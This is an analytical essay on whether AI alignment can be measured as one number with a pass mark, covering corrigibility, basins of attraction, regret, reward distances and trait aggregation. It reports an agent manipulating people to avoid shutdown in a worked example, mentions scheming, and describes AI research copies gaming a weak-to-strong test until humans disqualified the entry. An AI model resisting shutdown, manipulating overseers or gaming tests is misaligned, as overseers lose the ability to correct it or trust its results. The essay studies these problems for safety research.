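# Is AI Alignment a Single Quantity With a Threshold?

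## What it means to say an AI must be "aligned enough"

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system's aims and conduct fit what the people it answers to want, and also the research field that tries to bring about that fit. People can stop and repair a weak program that pursues the wrong thing, but they may not be able to do so with a system that plans better than they do. Most of the field's worry is therefore about very capable systems. One plan is to let AI do much of the work of aligning them. People align a first system, it helps them align a stronger one, and so on. Under this plan, people only have to align the first system correctly, or at least well enough.

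It is unclear whether alignment has a scale, as warmth does, on which some point is good enough, though the phrase "aligned enough" suggests that it does.

### Aims, correction and successors

Even the word "aligned" is hard to define precisely. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives a narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. The definition covers motives but not knowledge or skill. An assistant that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator likes them still counts as aligned. So does an AI that tries to build an aligned AI but builds an unaligned one. This is a problem for the plan above, because the first system could have faultless motives and still fail at building the next. Anyone relying on such a system has to consider its competence as well as its motives.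 Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because it is unclear how to apply a word like "motive" to a machine.

Corrigibility is a disposition to accept and assist correction by the people in charge. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced the idea in *Corrigibility* because they expected capable agents to lack it by default. An agent that maximizes some goal will usually achieve less of it if people switch the agent off or give it a different goal, so it has a reason to resist. A corrigible agent, in their account, meets at least four requirements. It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off; it does not manipulate or deceive its programmers; it repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them; and it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it even as it builds new systems, so any agents it creates must be corrigible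 too.

A reward for accepting shutdown has to be exactly the right size, or the agent will have a reason to influence whether it gets shut down. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for carrying on with its job and 4 for shutting down if someone presses the off button, and there is an even chance that someone will. If the agent leaves people alone, it averages 7 points. If it can give up 1 point of its job score to talk people out of pressing, and so cut the chance of a press to 10 percent, it averages 8.5, so it manipulates them. With a shutdown reward of 20, it does better by provoking people into pressing. Only a reward of exactly 10, the same as for carrying on, removes any reason to influence them either way. Soares and colleagues proved the general version of this, and concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. If all of alignment is like this, an AI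 would have to be exactly aligned to be aligned enough.

A successor is an AI system that an earlier AI system helps to design, train or check. Successors already exist, and *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment with part of this work. Anthropic gave nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of finding ways for a strong model to learn well from a weaker model's flawed examples. The score ran from 0, where the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, to 1, where it does as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the copies reached 0.97 after five more days. The best method brought no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on a production model. The copies also cheated. For example, one noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it skipped the teacher and told the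 strong model to pick that answer. The humans caught this and disqualified the entry. It is unclear whether such a researcher is aligned enough, because it did much useful work under people who could check it but also gamed the test when it saw a way to.

People who build AI systems do talk about alignment in terms of "enough". In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, describes the goal as a model that matches human researchers at alignment research and that they can trust with it because it is "sufficiently aligned". He thinks building such a model is much easier than aligning a superintelligence directly. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes what people would have to estimate at each step in a chain of successive AI agents. They must estimate the probability that the next agent is not scheming, which roughly means secretly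 working against its developers. If that agent will also do alignment research, they must estimate the probability that people can assess its research well enough to judge the agent after it.

### Christiano's basin of attraction

The best-known reason to think that "close enough" might be enough comes from Christiano's short essay *Corrigibility* (2017). It uses the idea of a basin of attraction, which comes from the study of changing systems and means the set of starting states from which a process moves to the same end state. For example, a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom.

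The argument starts from the premise that ordinary agents prefer to build agents that share their preferences. If developers try to give an AI their preferences and it ends up with a slightly distorted version, it builds a successor with that version or a more distorted one, so the error persists or grows.

A corrigible agent, by contrast, prefers successors that share its *overseer's* preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it will know that the overseer wants it to understand them better. So it tries to make its successor more accurate than itself, and the successor, if it is also corrigible, does the same. A range of imperfect starting points therefore leads to the same place. Developers don't have to build an agent that shares humanity's values exactly, only one "close enough" to be corrigible, because this process then corrects the remaining errors. Christiano compares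 this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, instead of along a balance beam.

Christiano argues that an agent with only a rough picture of human preferences should still get this part right, because some of those preferences are easy to predict. An agent does not need a detailed model of human psychology to work out that people want their robot to turn off when they press the button, or that they do not want it to lie to them. A more capable agent should predict such things better, so this kind of corrigibility should survive growth in capability.

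An error of the same size in an agent's values can be harmless or ruinous, depending on why the agent accepts correction. Christiano has in mind an agent that acts on the overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that it be correctable. The essay contrasts this with an agent that has its own copy of the overseer's long-term values and accepts correction only as a means to them. With the second agent, a slight difference in values turns agent and overseer into adversaries, and corrigibility breaks down completely. "Close" therefore has to mean close enough that the agent stays disposed to accept correction, not simply a short distance from the overseer's values.

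Christiano grants that some "small" changes to a mind would still push it out of the basin, so the task is to build agents whose likely errors keep them inside it. He also grants that an agent that *learns* corrigibility can fail as any learned behavior can, and he gives about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that is important for analyzing AI systems. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) restates the idea as the "corrigibility attractor hypothesis", which holds that a model trained only for corrigibility might find reasons to become even better at empowering the people it serves. Researchers disagree about how wide the basin is and whether it has the right shape, and *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* adds that approximate alignment at the start is not enough unless the agents also maintain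 it.

### Four assumptions in one phrase

Someone who says that a first system must be "aligned enough", and means it the way one means "warm enough", has assumed four things:

1. For any two AI systems, one is more aligned than the other or they are level.
2. A single number (a scalar) can express that ranking.
3. One cutoff on that number serves for all systems and all situations.
4. The outcome changes in kind at the cutoff, which makes it a threshold in the proper sense.

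Each of the four can fail while the ones above it on the list hold. They are easy to treat as one because temperature satisfies all four, at least for boiling water at a fixed pressure.

Developers already compare systems as though any two could be ranked by alignment. In June 2026, Anthropic placed its model Mythos 5 roughly level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of all its other earlier models. In July, Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model yet on its automated behavioral audit. In such an audit, as Leike describes it, one AI tries to provoke the model into misbehaving and another judges the transcript. Leike calls this metric "very imperfect" but thinks it is the best available. The audit certainly ranks models by score, though that ranking may not match how aligned they are.

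An AI can have one part of alignment without another. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that corrigibility and net benefit to humans are logically independent. An agent can respond to every human intervention and still produce bad outcomes, or ignore human control and produce good outcomes on balance. Suppose two systems each run a hospital's drug supply. One stops whenever anyone tells it to but orders the wrong drugs, while the other keeps every ward stocked but has disabled its off switch. Each is better in a different respect, so we can't say which is more aligned without a rule for trading those respects against each other. Mathematicians call a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked a partial order.

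Even if a rule determines which of any two systems is more aligned, there may be no single number that matches its rankings. Suppose a committee scores three systems from 1 to 3 on three traits, where a trait is any separately measurable part of alignment, and calls one system more aligned than another if it scores higher on at least two traits.

| System | Honesty | Acceptance of correction | Avoidance of harm |
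|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on honesty and acceptance of correction. B beats C on honesty and avoidance of harm. C beats A on acceptance of correction and avoidance of harm. Each pair has a winner, but no one can give the three systems numbers that match these results, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. The committee could add up the scores instead, but every system totals 6, and adding assumes that the three traits matter equally, which someone would have to defend.

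Even if everyone agreed to measure alignment by the rate at which a system does something its operators would seriously object to, the acceptable rate would depend on how the system is used. One such action in ten thousand may be fine for a system that drafts letters for a person who reads each one before sending it. If the same system checked a successor's training, unattended, over a million steps, that rate would produce about a hundred objectionable actions, any of which might affect the successor.

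Something similar has already come up with a real model. In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged the model to be its best-aligned release so far, but also more capable than any predecessor and used more autonomously. In the model's system card, quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, the company concluded that the model was its best-aligned on essentially every dimension it could measure, yet likely posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. These are a developer's judgments about its own product, and the risk is an estimate, not a count of accidents. Still, a company that judges its best-aligned model to pose the greatest alignment-related risk is evidently not applying one fixed cutoff to one score.

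Finally, a cutoff can apply to every system without marking a sharp change in outcomes. Suppose expected harm falls by the same small amount with each extra point on the scale. A regulator could still set a pass mark of 90 for everyone, for good administrative reasons. But the mark wouldn't separate success from disaster, because a system at 89 would be expected to do only slightly more harm than one at 91.

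If Christiano's basin exists, its edge would mark a change in kind that a pass mark lacks, because errors get corrected only inside the basin. The basin would not also provide a single scale of alignment, and the argument does not need one. A basin is a region, and we can know that two marbles are both inside a bowl without knowing which is "more inside". One can therefore consistently accept the basin argument and deny that alignment is a single quantity, or think that alignment is a single quantity and that no basin exists.

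### Where Critch and Krueger drew the line

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) ask where to put the threshold between "not very well aligned" and "misaligned" for what they call a prepotent AI. Deploying such a system would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, in a way that no group of humans could stop or reverse, even if they all agreed to try. They set the threshold at human survival, so a prepotent AI is misaligned if its deployment would bring about conditions in which the human species cannot survive.

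This definition is admirably precise, and it marks a change in kind if anything does. But it sorts systems by their outcomes rather than their traits. Two systems with different faults, say one that deceives its operators and one that obeys a reckless operator to the letter, fall on the same side of the threshold if both would make the Earth unsurvivable. A developer with a full set of honesty and obedience scores for a finished system could not tell from them which side it is on, since the answer also depends on what happens once the system is running. The definition also doesn't rank systems on the survivable side by how well aligned they are. A prepotent system that permanently took every decision out of human hands but kept people alive would not count as misaligned. Critch and Krueger allow for this by noting that a different threshold might make sense in contexts less focused on survival.

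Critch and Krueger also leave open whether system A brings about unsurvivable conditions if it builds system B and B brings them about. They observe that any scientific claim about what a system will not "bring about" has to settle this question. It is central for an AI whose main job is to help make the next AI, because the answer determines whether its own alignment includes what all the systems it helps build go on to do.

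If alignment can't be measured on a single scale, "aligned enough" might still mean something. Alignment may have many dimensions, in which case a system could need enough honesty and, separately, enough acceptance of correction, and no combined score would show whether it had enough of both. What counts as enough may also depend on the situation, so that the same model is aligned enough to answer questions in a chat window but not to run a company's servers overnight. Or the tolerance for misalignment (the most that a system can have without causing the failure in question) may shrink as systems become more capable. The most pessimistic writers think it shrinks until partial alignment gives no protection at all.

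## Ways to define alignment as one number

The committee in the last section's example could rank any two systems but could not score them, because its rankings were circular. For a number to express a ranking, the ranking must be complete, leaving no pair unranked, and transitive (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). These conditions are enough for a finite list of systems, which can be put in order and numbered. For an infinite range of possible systems, it is enough if the ranking is also continuous, which roughly means that a tiny change to a system never moves it past others that were clearly better or worse. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) draws on this result, which the economist Gérard Debreu proved about people's preferences.

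Scores based only on a ranking show the order of the systems, but not how far apart they are. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 express the same ranking as scores of 1, 2 and 100. A pass mark can still separate the systems that pass from those that fail, but it can't show how far a system is from passing. If the third system just passes, the second falls short by 1 point on the first set of scores and by 98 on the other. Talking about a margin of safety, or calling a system "nearly" aligned enough, requires a scale on which the size of these differences is meaningful.

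Choices between gambles can supply a numerical scale. Suppose people like outcome A best and outcome C least, and would be equally happy with outcome B for certain or a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C. If A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, then B is worth 0.9. Because that number reflects a choice people would make, it is meaningful to say that going from C to B gains nine times as much as going from B to A. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions has values of this kind. These values apply to outcomes, and there are several ways to derive values for AI systems from them.

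### Regret

The most direct way is regret, the value that people lose by letting the AI choose. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, turned it into a definition of alignment with a cutoff:

V(best, s) − V(AI, s) ≤ ε, for every state s

V(best, s) is the most value that people could expect, by their own standards, from situation s onward if every choice were ideal. V(AI, s) is the value they can expect if the AI makes the choices. An AI is "ε-value aligned" if V(AI, s) falls short of V(best, s) by at most ε in every situation the AI might be in, where ε is the loss people are prepared to allow. It is exactly aligned if this holds with ε at 0. An AI's score is therefore its largest shortfall in any situation.

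Brown and colleagues wanted a short set of questions that AIs within the allowed loss would pass and all others would fail, with known rates of false passes and false failures. In a driving simulation, one six-question test classified every AI correctly when a program stood in for the human. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, the test was right 72 percent of the time.

The definition applies only "in environment E", meaning one fixed set of states, actions and consequences. A small example shows why it has to. Two AIs choose among the outcomes A, B and C, and each picks whatever it values most:

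| Outcome | Value to people | Value to AI 1 | Value to AI 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

When all three outcomes are available, AI 1 picks B, which is 0.1 worse for people than A, so its regret is 0.1. AI 2 picks A, so its regret is 0. If A is unavailable, AI 1 still picks B, which is now the best option, and its regret is 0. AI 2 picks C, and its regret is 0.9. The ranking has reversed although neither AI has changed. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives nearly the same case, an agent that looks reliable while its first choice is available but otherwise chooses the outcome people like least.

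Regret is therefore a single number only once someone fixes the options. One way around this is to average over different sets of options. If A is missing in a fraction p of cases, AI 1's average regret is 0.1 × (1 − p) and AI 2's is 0.9 × p, so AI 2 has lower average regret as long as A is missing less than one time in ten. Another way is to compare worst cases, where AI 1 has lower regret (0.1 against 0.9) however rarely A is missing. Either rule produces a single number, but someone has to choose the rule, and anyone who averages also has to guess how often each situation will come up.

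The worst case can be checked, at least in theory. Brown and colleagues proved that two carefully built test environments are enough to establish ε-value alignment across an infinite family of environments with the same states and the same human rewards. The proof assumes that the AI is perfectly rational and that the tester can build any environment and read off the AI's entire plan of action in it, which nobody can do with a language model.

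Berdoz and Wattenhofer later loosened the definition by adding a probability. They call an AI's way of choosing actions "probably approximately aligned" if, from any given state, it comes within ε of the best achievable welfare with probability at least 1 − δ. They measure welfare by combining everyone's satisfaction into one number, using a formula with an adjustable setting. The setting ranges from counting only the worst-off person's satisfaction to counting only the best-off person's, with the ordinary average in between. Changing it could reverse the ranking of two AIs.

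They then prove that such a way of choosing exists if the AI's designers have an accurate enough model of how the world responds to its actions. For example, suppose people allow a loss of 1 percent of the possible range of welfare, and each step into the future counts 90 percent as much as the one before. Then the model's error, on a common measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities, has to stay below about 1.25 billionths. Halving the allowed loss cuts the permitted error to a quarter. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a less accurate model might also work. The condition gets steadily harder to satisfy as ε shrinks, but no value of ε is special in the formula, so whoever sets the standard has to choose the cutoff.

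### Distances between reward functions

AI 2 looked perfect while A was available because regret depends on what the AI picks, not on how it ranks the other options. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) orders measures of error from weak ones, which only require the AI to get the best action right, to strong ones, which require the whole structure of rewards to match. Reward distances are stronger than regret because they compare the AI's reward function (the rule that assigns a value to each thing that can happen) directly with people's.

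Subtracting one set of rewards from the other doesn't work. Doubling every reward greatly changes the numbers without changing the best behavior. An AI that gets 0.001 for A and nothing for C has almost the same rewards as one that gets nothing for A and 0.001 for C, but the two make opposite choices.

Gleave and colleagues dealt with this in a measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first strips out bonuses that an agent earns on reaching a state and gives back on leaving it, since these never change which behavior is best. It then takes the correlation ρ between the two stripped reward functions over a chosen spread of situations, and converts it to a distance between 0 and 1:

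distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

For the choice among A, B and C, with equal weight on each, the stripping step only subtracts each party's average. AI 1 is then at a distance of 0.09 from people's values and AI 2 at 0.82. These distances stay the same when A becomes unavailable, so the ranking no longer flips. But they no longer measure loss. When all three outcomes are available, AI 2 causes people no loss even though it is very far from their values.

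The distance does limit the loss. Gleave and colleagues proved that an AI that acts perfectly on its own rewards has a regret of at most

16 × K × (size of people's reward function) × distance / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor (0.9 in the example above) and K is larger if the AI spends its time in situations that the chosen spread barely covered. So regret goes to zero as the distance does, even in environments that nobody has tested. The guarantee is loose, though. In a toy world with 10 states and 4 actions, K can be as high as 400, and at a distance of 0.01 the formula would then allow a regret larger than anything an AI in that world could possibly cause. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) proposes a successor to EPIC with an upper bound of its own.

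Gleave and colleagues point out, however, that no reward distance can guarantee high regret in every environment. For example, if the world moves to a random state whatever the AI does, an AI whose values are exactly opposite to people's does as well as any other.

For a fixed environment, there is a better measure than EPIC. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, objected that EPIC's guarantee compares the loss with the size of the reward function, when it should compare it with the gap in reward between the best and worst possible behavior. If that gap is small, even a slight loss can take up all of it. Their STARC distances (for "standardised reward comparison") also ignore differences in reward that average to zero over an action's possible results, weighted by their probability. If a change in behavior doesn't lower the AI's expected reward, the loss to people, as a share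 of the gap between the best and worst behavior, is at most a constant times the distance. For some such change, the loss is at least another constant times the distance. A small STARC distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret. This makes it a good candidate for the distance between two sets of values, if there is a single such distance.

Skalse and colleagues proved that any other measure with both guarantees must agree with theirs up to constant factors, but such measures can still rank AIs differently. Suppose one measure puts two AIs at distances of 0.2 and 0.3 from people's values, and another always gives a distance between one and three times as large. The second measure could put them at 0.5 and 0.4, reversing which AI is closer.

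In practice, the distances can also rank reward functions correctly and still lead to a badly wrong cutoff. Across 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small simulated worlds, the correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Skalse and colleagues then used sampling to estimate distances, on a scale from 0 to 2, in a continuous simulated environment where exact calculation is impractical. A reward function equivalent to the true one scored 0.90, when it should have scored 0. One with a second target added scored 1.26, a random one 1.38 and the exact opposite 1.71. These scores are in the expected order, but a pass mark of 0.5 would have rejected even the equivalent reward function.

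Even the middle of the scale is easy to misread. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses a version that runs from 0 for the same preferences to 1 for opposite ones, and says two unrelated reward functions score 0.5. The formula gives about 0.71, because it measures the straight-line distance between two points on a sphere, not the angle between them. AI 2, at 0.82, is therefore further from people's values than an unrelated reward function would be.

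STARC distances depend on the environment, and a slight change in the environment can change them greatly. Suppose a job succeeds half the time. One reward function gives 1 whatever happens. Another gives 1,001 for success and −999 for failure, which also averages 1, so both give an agent the same reason to take the job. If the chance of success rises to 51 percent, the second average rises to 21. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves more generally that reward functions that produce identical behavior in one environment can be at the maximum distance of 1 in another, even if the two environments differ in a single state. An AI's behavior in training therefore can't guarantee a small distance after deployment.

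The acceptable distance also depends on how much training follows, and more training may require a smaller distance. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the angle between the training reward function and the true one to calculate when to stop training, before the true reward can start to fall.

Developers of language models can usually inspect the reward they train with, but not the aims of the resulting model. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified kind of model that a less accurate reward can produce a better model. Training strengthens good answers partly in proportion to how often the model already gives them, so a common, mediocre answer can crowd out a rare, excellent one for a very long time. Mistakenly scoring the mediocre answer too low prevents this. Shang and colleagues built measures of the reward that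 account for how harmful each error is. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy did, though sometimes still weakly.

### The probability of an acceptable outcome

A simpler number skips values altogether and counts successes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, assume a verifier that marks every possible course of events as either acceptable or not. They call a system's effects "δ-aligned" if

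P(acceptable) ≥ 1 − δ

For a fixed situation, this definition always gives a scalar, because every system has some probability of success. Any two systems can be compared, and the size of the difference is meaningful. For example, a rise from 98 to 99 percent removes one failure per hundred attempts. This works however many dimensions alignment has, because every kind of failure counts toward the same total.

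Both the situation and the meaning of "acceptable" have to be fixed. If A and B are both acceptable, AI 1 and AI 2 succeed every time when all three outcomes are available, but AI 2 always fails when A is missing. If only A is acceptable, AI 1 fails even when A is available. Someone has to make the hard judgments about values before the verifier can exist.

The cutoff, δ, is the highest failure rate someone will accept. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show how much review it takes to check that a system meets it. Suppose people want at most a 5 percent chance of passing a system whose failure rate is above δ. If δ is 1 percent, a person has to review about 300 simulated sequences of events and find every one acceptable. If δ is one in a million, the number is about 3 million. The number of reviews grows smoothly as δ shrinks, and no value of δ marks a point where the system becomes a different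 kind of thing.

This check also depends on the reviewer recognizing failure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a chatbot that is trained to make people happy and learns to do so by making them less intelligent. A reviewer reading the conversations might see only that users are cheerful and miss the harm.

Outcomes can differ in kind even though the probability has no natural cutoff. Critch and Krueger draw a line at human survival, which would make a reasonable verifier. But if a system has a 99 percent chance of leaving the Earth survivable, whether it is aligned enough depends on whether people will accept a 1 percent chance of extinction, which isn't a fact about the system. At a real threshold, such as the edge of Christiano's basin if it exists, a small change in the system's initial errors would make the probability of success drop steeply, whatever the chosen δ.

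A probability of failure alone also counts a typing error and a wiped database as one failure each. In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) therefore proposes two limits, one on the probability of breaking a rule and one on the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. The institution that uses the AI sets both, and Duffey describes the trade-off as "inherently value-laden". Every system still either passes or fails, but the two limits don't determine whether a system that makes frequent, small mistakes is more aligned than one that makes rare, huge ones.

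### SAHOO's Goal Drift Index

Regret and reward distances both require someone to write down what people value, which nobody can do in full. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, measure something easier to get at. They had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, revise its own answers to 189 coding, mathematics and truthfulness tasks over as many as 20 cycles. To check whether the model was drifting from its original goals, they computed a Goal Drift Index from four signals:

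GDI = 0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary

The meaning signal compares numerical summaries of the first answer and the current one. The distribution signal tracks how the spread of recent answers has shifted. The structure signal covers features such as length, line count and the use of lists, and the vocabulary signal covers how often each word appears. The GDI averages these signals, so a low score on one can offset a high score on another. A GDI above 0.44 counts as too much drift.

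Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and cutoff that best reproduced people's labels of which answers had drifted substantially. The labels came from a small calibration run of 18 tasks with three cycles each, or 54 observations, though another passage gives the total as six tasks. The appendix describes a separate cutoff for each type of task, but the results use 0.44 for all three types. There is no evidence that the model's goals change at that value.

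The index measures drift in outputs, not misalignment. A model that starts out dishonest and stays that way hardly drifts, while one that replaces a false answer with a true one does, and it may drift further if it also reformats the answer as a list. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their detectors may miss a misaligned starting point. In their own results on the truthfulness tasks, the GDI averaged 0.354, well under the cutoff, even though the model's answers broke the rules 170 times, 91 of them by making things up. They caught these violations only because they tracked rule-breaking with a separate score.

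The index could still be useful as an alarm if crossing a threshold reliably came before trouble. Sahoo and colleagues report that the tasks that never settled down crossed a threshold early, after 4.5 cycles on average, which would give people time to step in. But their figures for how many tasks settled down conflict. One sentence gives both 27.5 percent and 173 of 189, which is 91.5 percent, while a table gives 91.0 percent. The alarm would have gone off for only a few tasks if 16 failed to settle, but if about 137 did, it would have gone off for most tasks and given people little reason to stop any particular one.

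## Combining several traits into one verdict

The Goal Drift Index averages four signals into one number. People could average the traits that make up alignment too, but different systems would pass under other ways of reaching a verdict.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) uses fifteen such traits, including honesty, transparency, corrigibility, caution about irreversible harm and concern for human welfare. Three are enough to show the problem. Suppose a developer tests three systems for honesty, acceptance of correction and judgment (choosing well when instructions don't cover the case). Each score is the share of test cases the system handled well.

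| System | Honesty | Acceptance of correction | Judgment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.767 |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.767 |
| R | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.767 |

### Averages and floors

An averaging rule adds up the trait scores, usually with a weight on each. With equal weights, the three systems tie, so the choice of weights determines which one ranks first. Doubling the weight on honesty puts P first, doubling it on acceptance of correction puts R first, and doubling it on judgment puts Q first.

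If we plot each system's three trait scores as a point in a cube, the points that average exactly 0.75 form a flat, sloping surface, and every system on or above it passes. A single threshold on the average therefore allows many different combinations of scores, some of them alarming. For example, a system that was honest in only a quarter of its tests would pass if it scored 1 on both other traits.

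Researchers do use this rule. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) calculates overall alignment as helpfulness plus honesty minus harm, divided by three, so a model can make up for 20 more points of harm with 20 more points of helpfulness. The paper's honesty score instead multiplies the share of answers that are truthful by the share that are informative. A model that answered "no comment" to everything would be truthful but never informative, so its honesty score would be 0, whereas averaging the two shares would give 50 percent. A very low score reduces a product more than it reduces an average. Multiplying would rank Q first (0.448), then R (0.432), then P (0.405).

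A floor rule passes a system only if every trait reaches its own minimum. A floor of 0.60 on all three traits rejects P because its judgment score is too low. Raising the floor to 0.68 also rejects R, whose honesty score is 0.03 too low, and leaves only Q. The passing region is a box in the best corner of the cube, and the threshold is a set of minimums, which someone also has to choose. Floors of 0.60 for honesty, 0.90 for acceptance of correction and 0.45 for judgment would pass P and R but reject Q.

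Setting a minimum score for each trait prevents a high score on one from making up for a low score on another, but passing becomes harder as the list of traits grows. Suppose a system is sound on all fifteen traits, and each test has an independent 5 percent chance of failing a sound system by mistake. The system would have a 54 percent chance of failing at least one test.

The same choice comes up when people combine a system's behavior across situations. *EigenBench* (2025) scores language models on their average-case alignment with a chosen list of values, and contrasts this with research on worst-case alignment, which looks for rare but catastrophic failures. The paper defends averages by arguing that when many AI agents interact, their collective behavior depends on how each usually behaves. That is a good reason to measure the average, but the average is not much help in judging a single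 system that could ruin its successor in one bad episode.

### Priority and dominance

Strict priority ranks the traits by importance and compares systems on the most important one, using the next only to break ties. With honesty first, the ranking is P, Q, R. With acceptance of correction first, it is R, P, Q, and with judgment first, it is Q, R, P.

Ranking systems by honesty first, and using other traits only to break ties, always produces a complete and transitive ranking. But if scores can take any value between 0 and 1, no single number can express that ranking. Each level of honesty would need its own stretch of the number line to hold all the systems that are equally honest but differ in other ways, and no two stretches could overlap. Each stretch would therefore contain a fraction that no other stretch contains, but there are more possible levels of honesty than fractions. The ranking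 fails Debreu's continuity condition, because a tiny gain in honesty can move a system past others that are far better in every other way.

Rounding the scores removes this problem. If every score has two decimal places, a weighted sum with weights of 10,201 for honesty, 101 for acceptance of correction and 1 for judgment reproduces the priority ranking exactly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* similarly uses large gaps between weights to design an agent. The agent scores its options separately on deference to people, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness, low impact and usefulness at its task, in that order of weight. The task reward is capped, so it can never make up for breaking a rule higher on the list. The paper proves that in a one-round game, the best policy for such an agent is always to wait for human approval, leave the switch alone and tell the truth.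 If the agent learns these scores imperfectly, the upper limit on its probability of breaking a rule rises in proportion to the error, so the guarantee weakens gradually instead of failing at a threshold.

To get a pass-or-fail verdict from a priority ranking, someone has to pick a standard system and pass every system that ranks at least as high. If Q is the standard and honesty comes first, every system with an honesty score above Q's 0.80 passes, even if it resists all correction and has terrible judgment. The other traits matter only for systems that score exactly 0.80 on honesty.

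It is also doubtful that honesty should always take priority. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) uses the old example of a murderer who asks whether the intended victim is hiding in your basement. Lying may be required in that case, so an AI that put honesty above everything could do the wrong thing. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a more plausible kind of priority, which ranks requirements in levels and considers the lower levels only once a system has satisfied the higher ones. The top level is in effect a minimum standard. For example, a robot sent by car to fetch coffee must not kill anyone on the way, but once it meets that requirement, it can focus on fetching the coffee.

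Dominance, the most cautious rule, ranks one system above another only if the first is at least as good on every trait and better on at least one. None of P, Q and R dominates another. A system that scored 0.70, 0.95 and 0.75 would dominate R, and calling it more aligned than R seems hard to dispute. But dominance would not rank that system against P or Q.

Dominance has no threshold of its own, but comparing systems with a standard that scores 0.60 on every trait sorts them into three groups. Q and R are better than the standard, systems that score lower on every trait are worse, and P is undecided, though a floor of 0.60 would reject it. If every combination of scores were equally common, about 6 percent of systems would be better than this standard, 22 percent would be worse and 72 percent would be undecided. With fifteen traits, more than 99.9 percent would be undecided, though far fewer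 would be if the traits tended to rise and fall together.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Another idea is to count each trait as a vote, like each member's vote in the earlier committee example. This also gives a circular result, because P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each on two of the three traits.

Such circles are common in real comparisons of AI models, at least for ordinary performance. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found them in 51 of the 57 subjects covered by a benchmark of exam questions. In formal logic, for example, when accuracy, speed and brevity each counted as one vote, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4.

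The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a famous theorem about combining voters' preferences. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, apply it to words such as "healthy" and "athletic", which depend on several underlying dimensions. They treat each dimension as a voter. Applied to alignment, the theorem concerns six conditions that a rule for combining traits might meet:

- **Order only.** The rule looks at which system is better on each trait, not by how much, and never compares a score on one trait with a score on another.
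- **Full ranking.** The result is complete and transitive.
- **Any scores.** The rule works for every possible combination of scores.
- **Unanimity.** A system that is better on every trait is better overall.
- **Independence.** How two systems compare doesn't depend on a third.
- **No dictator.** No single trait settles every comparison in which the systems differ on it.

With several traits and at least three systems, no rule for combining the traits meets all six conditions. Majority voting and dominance both fail to give a full ranking. Voting among the traits can go in circles, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, while dominance can't rank two systems when each is better on a different trait. Strict priority makes the top trait a dictator, because the other traits count only when two systems tie on it.

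Adding up each system's position on each trait (first, second, third) violates independence. P, Q and R tie under this rule, with 6 points each. Suppose we add a system S that scores 0.85, 0.50 and 0.40. S is worse than P on every trait, and no one would deploy it. But S ranks between P and Q on honesty, which pushes Q and R down a place and leaves P in the lead. Gordienko and colleagues found similar reversals in 44 of their 57 subjects.

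They also looked for cases where voting gives a consistent ranking. It does when the models can be placed in a line so that, on each measure, the ranking peaks at one spot and falls with distance from it. This condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures that they tried. It fails for P, Q and R because the system in the middle of the line must never come last, and each of the three comes last on at least one measure.

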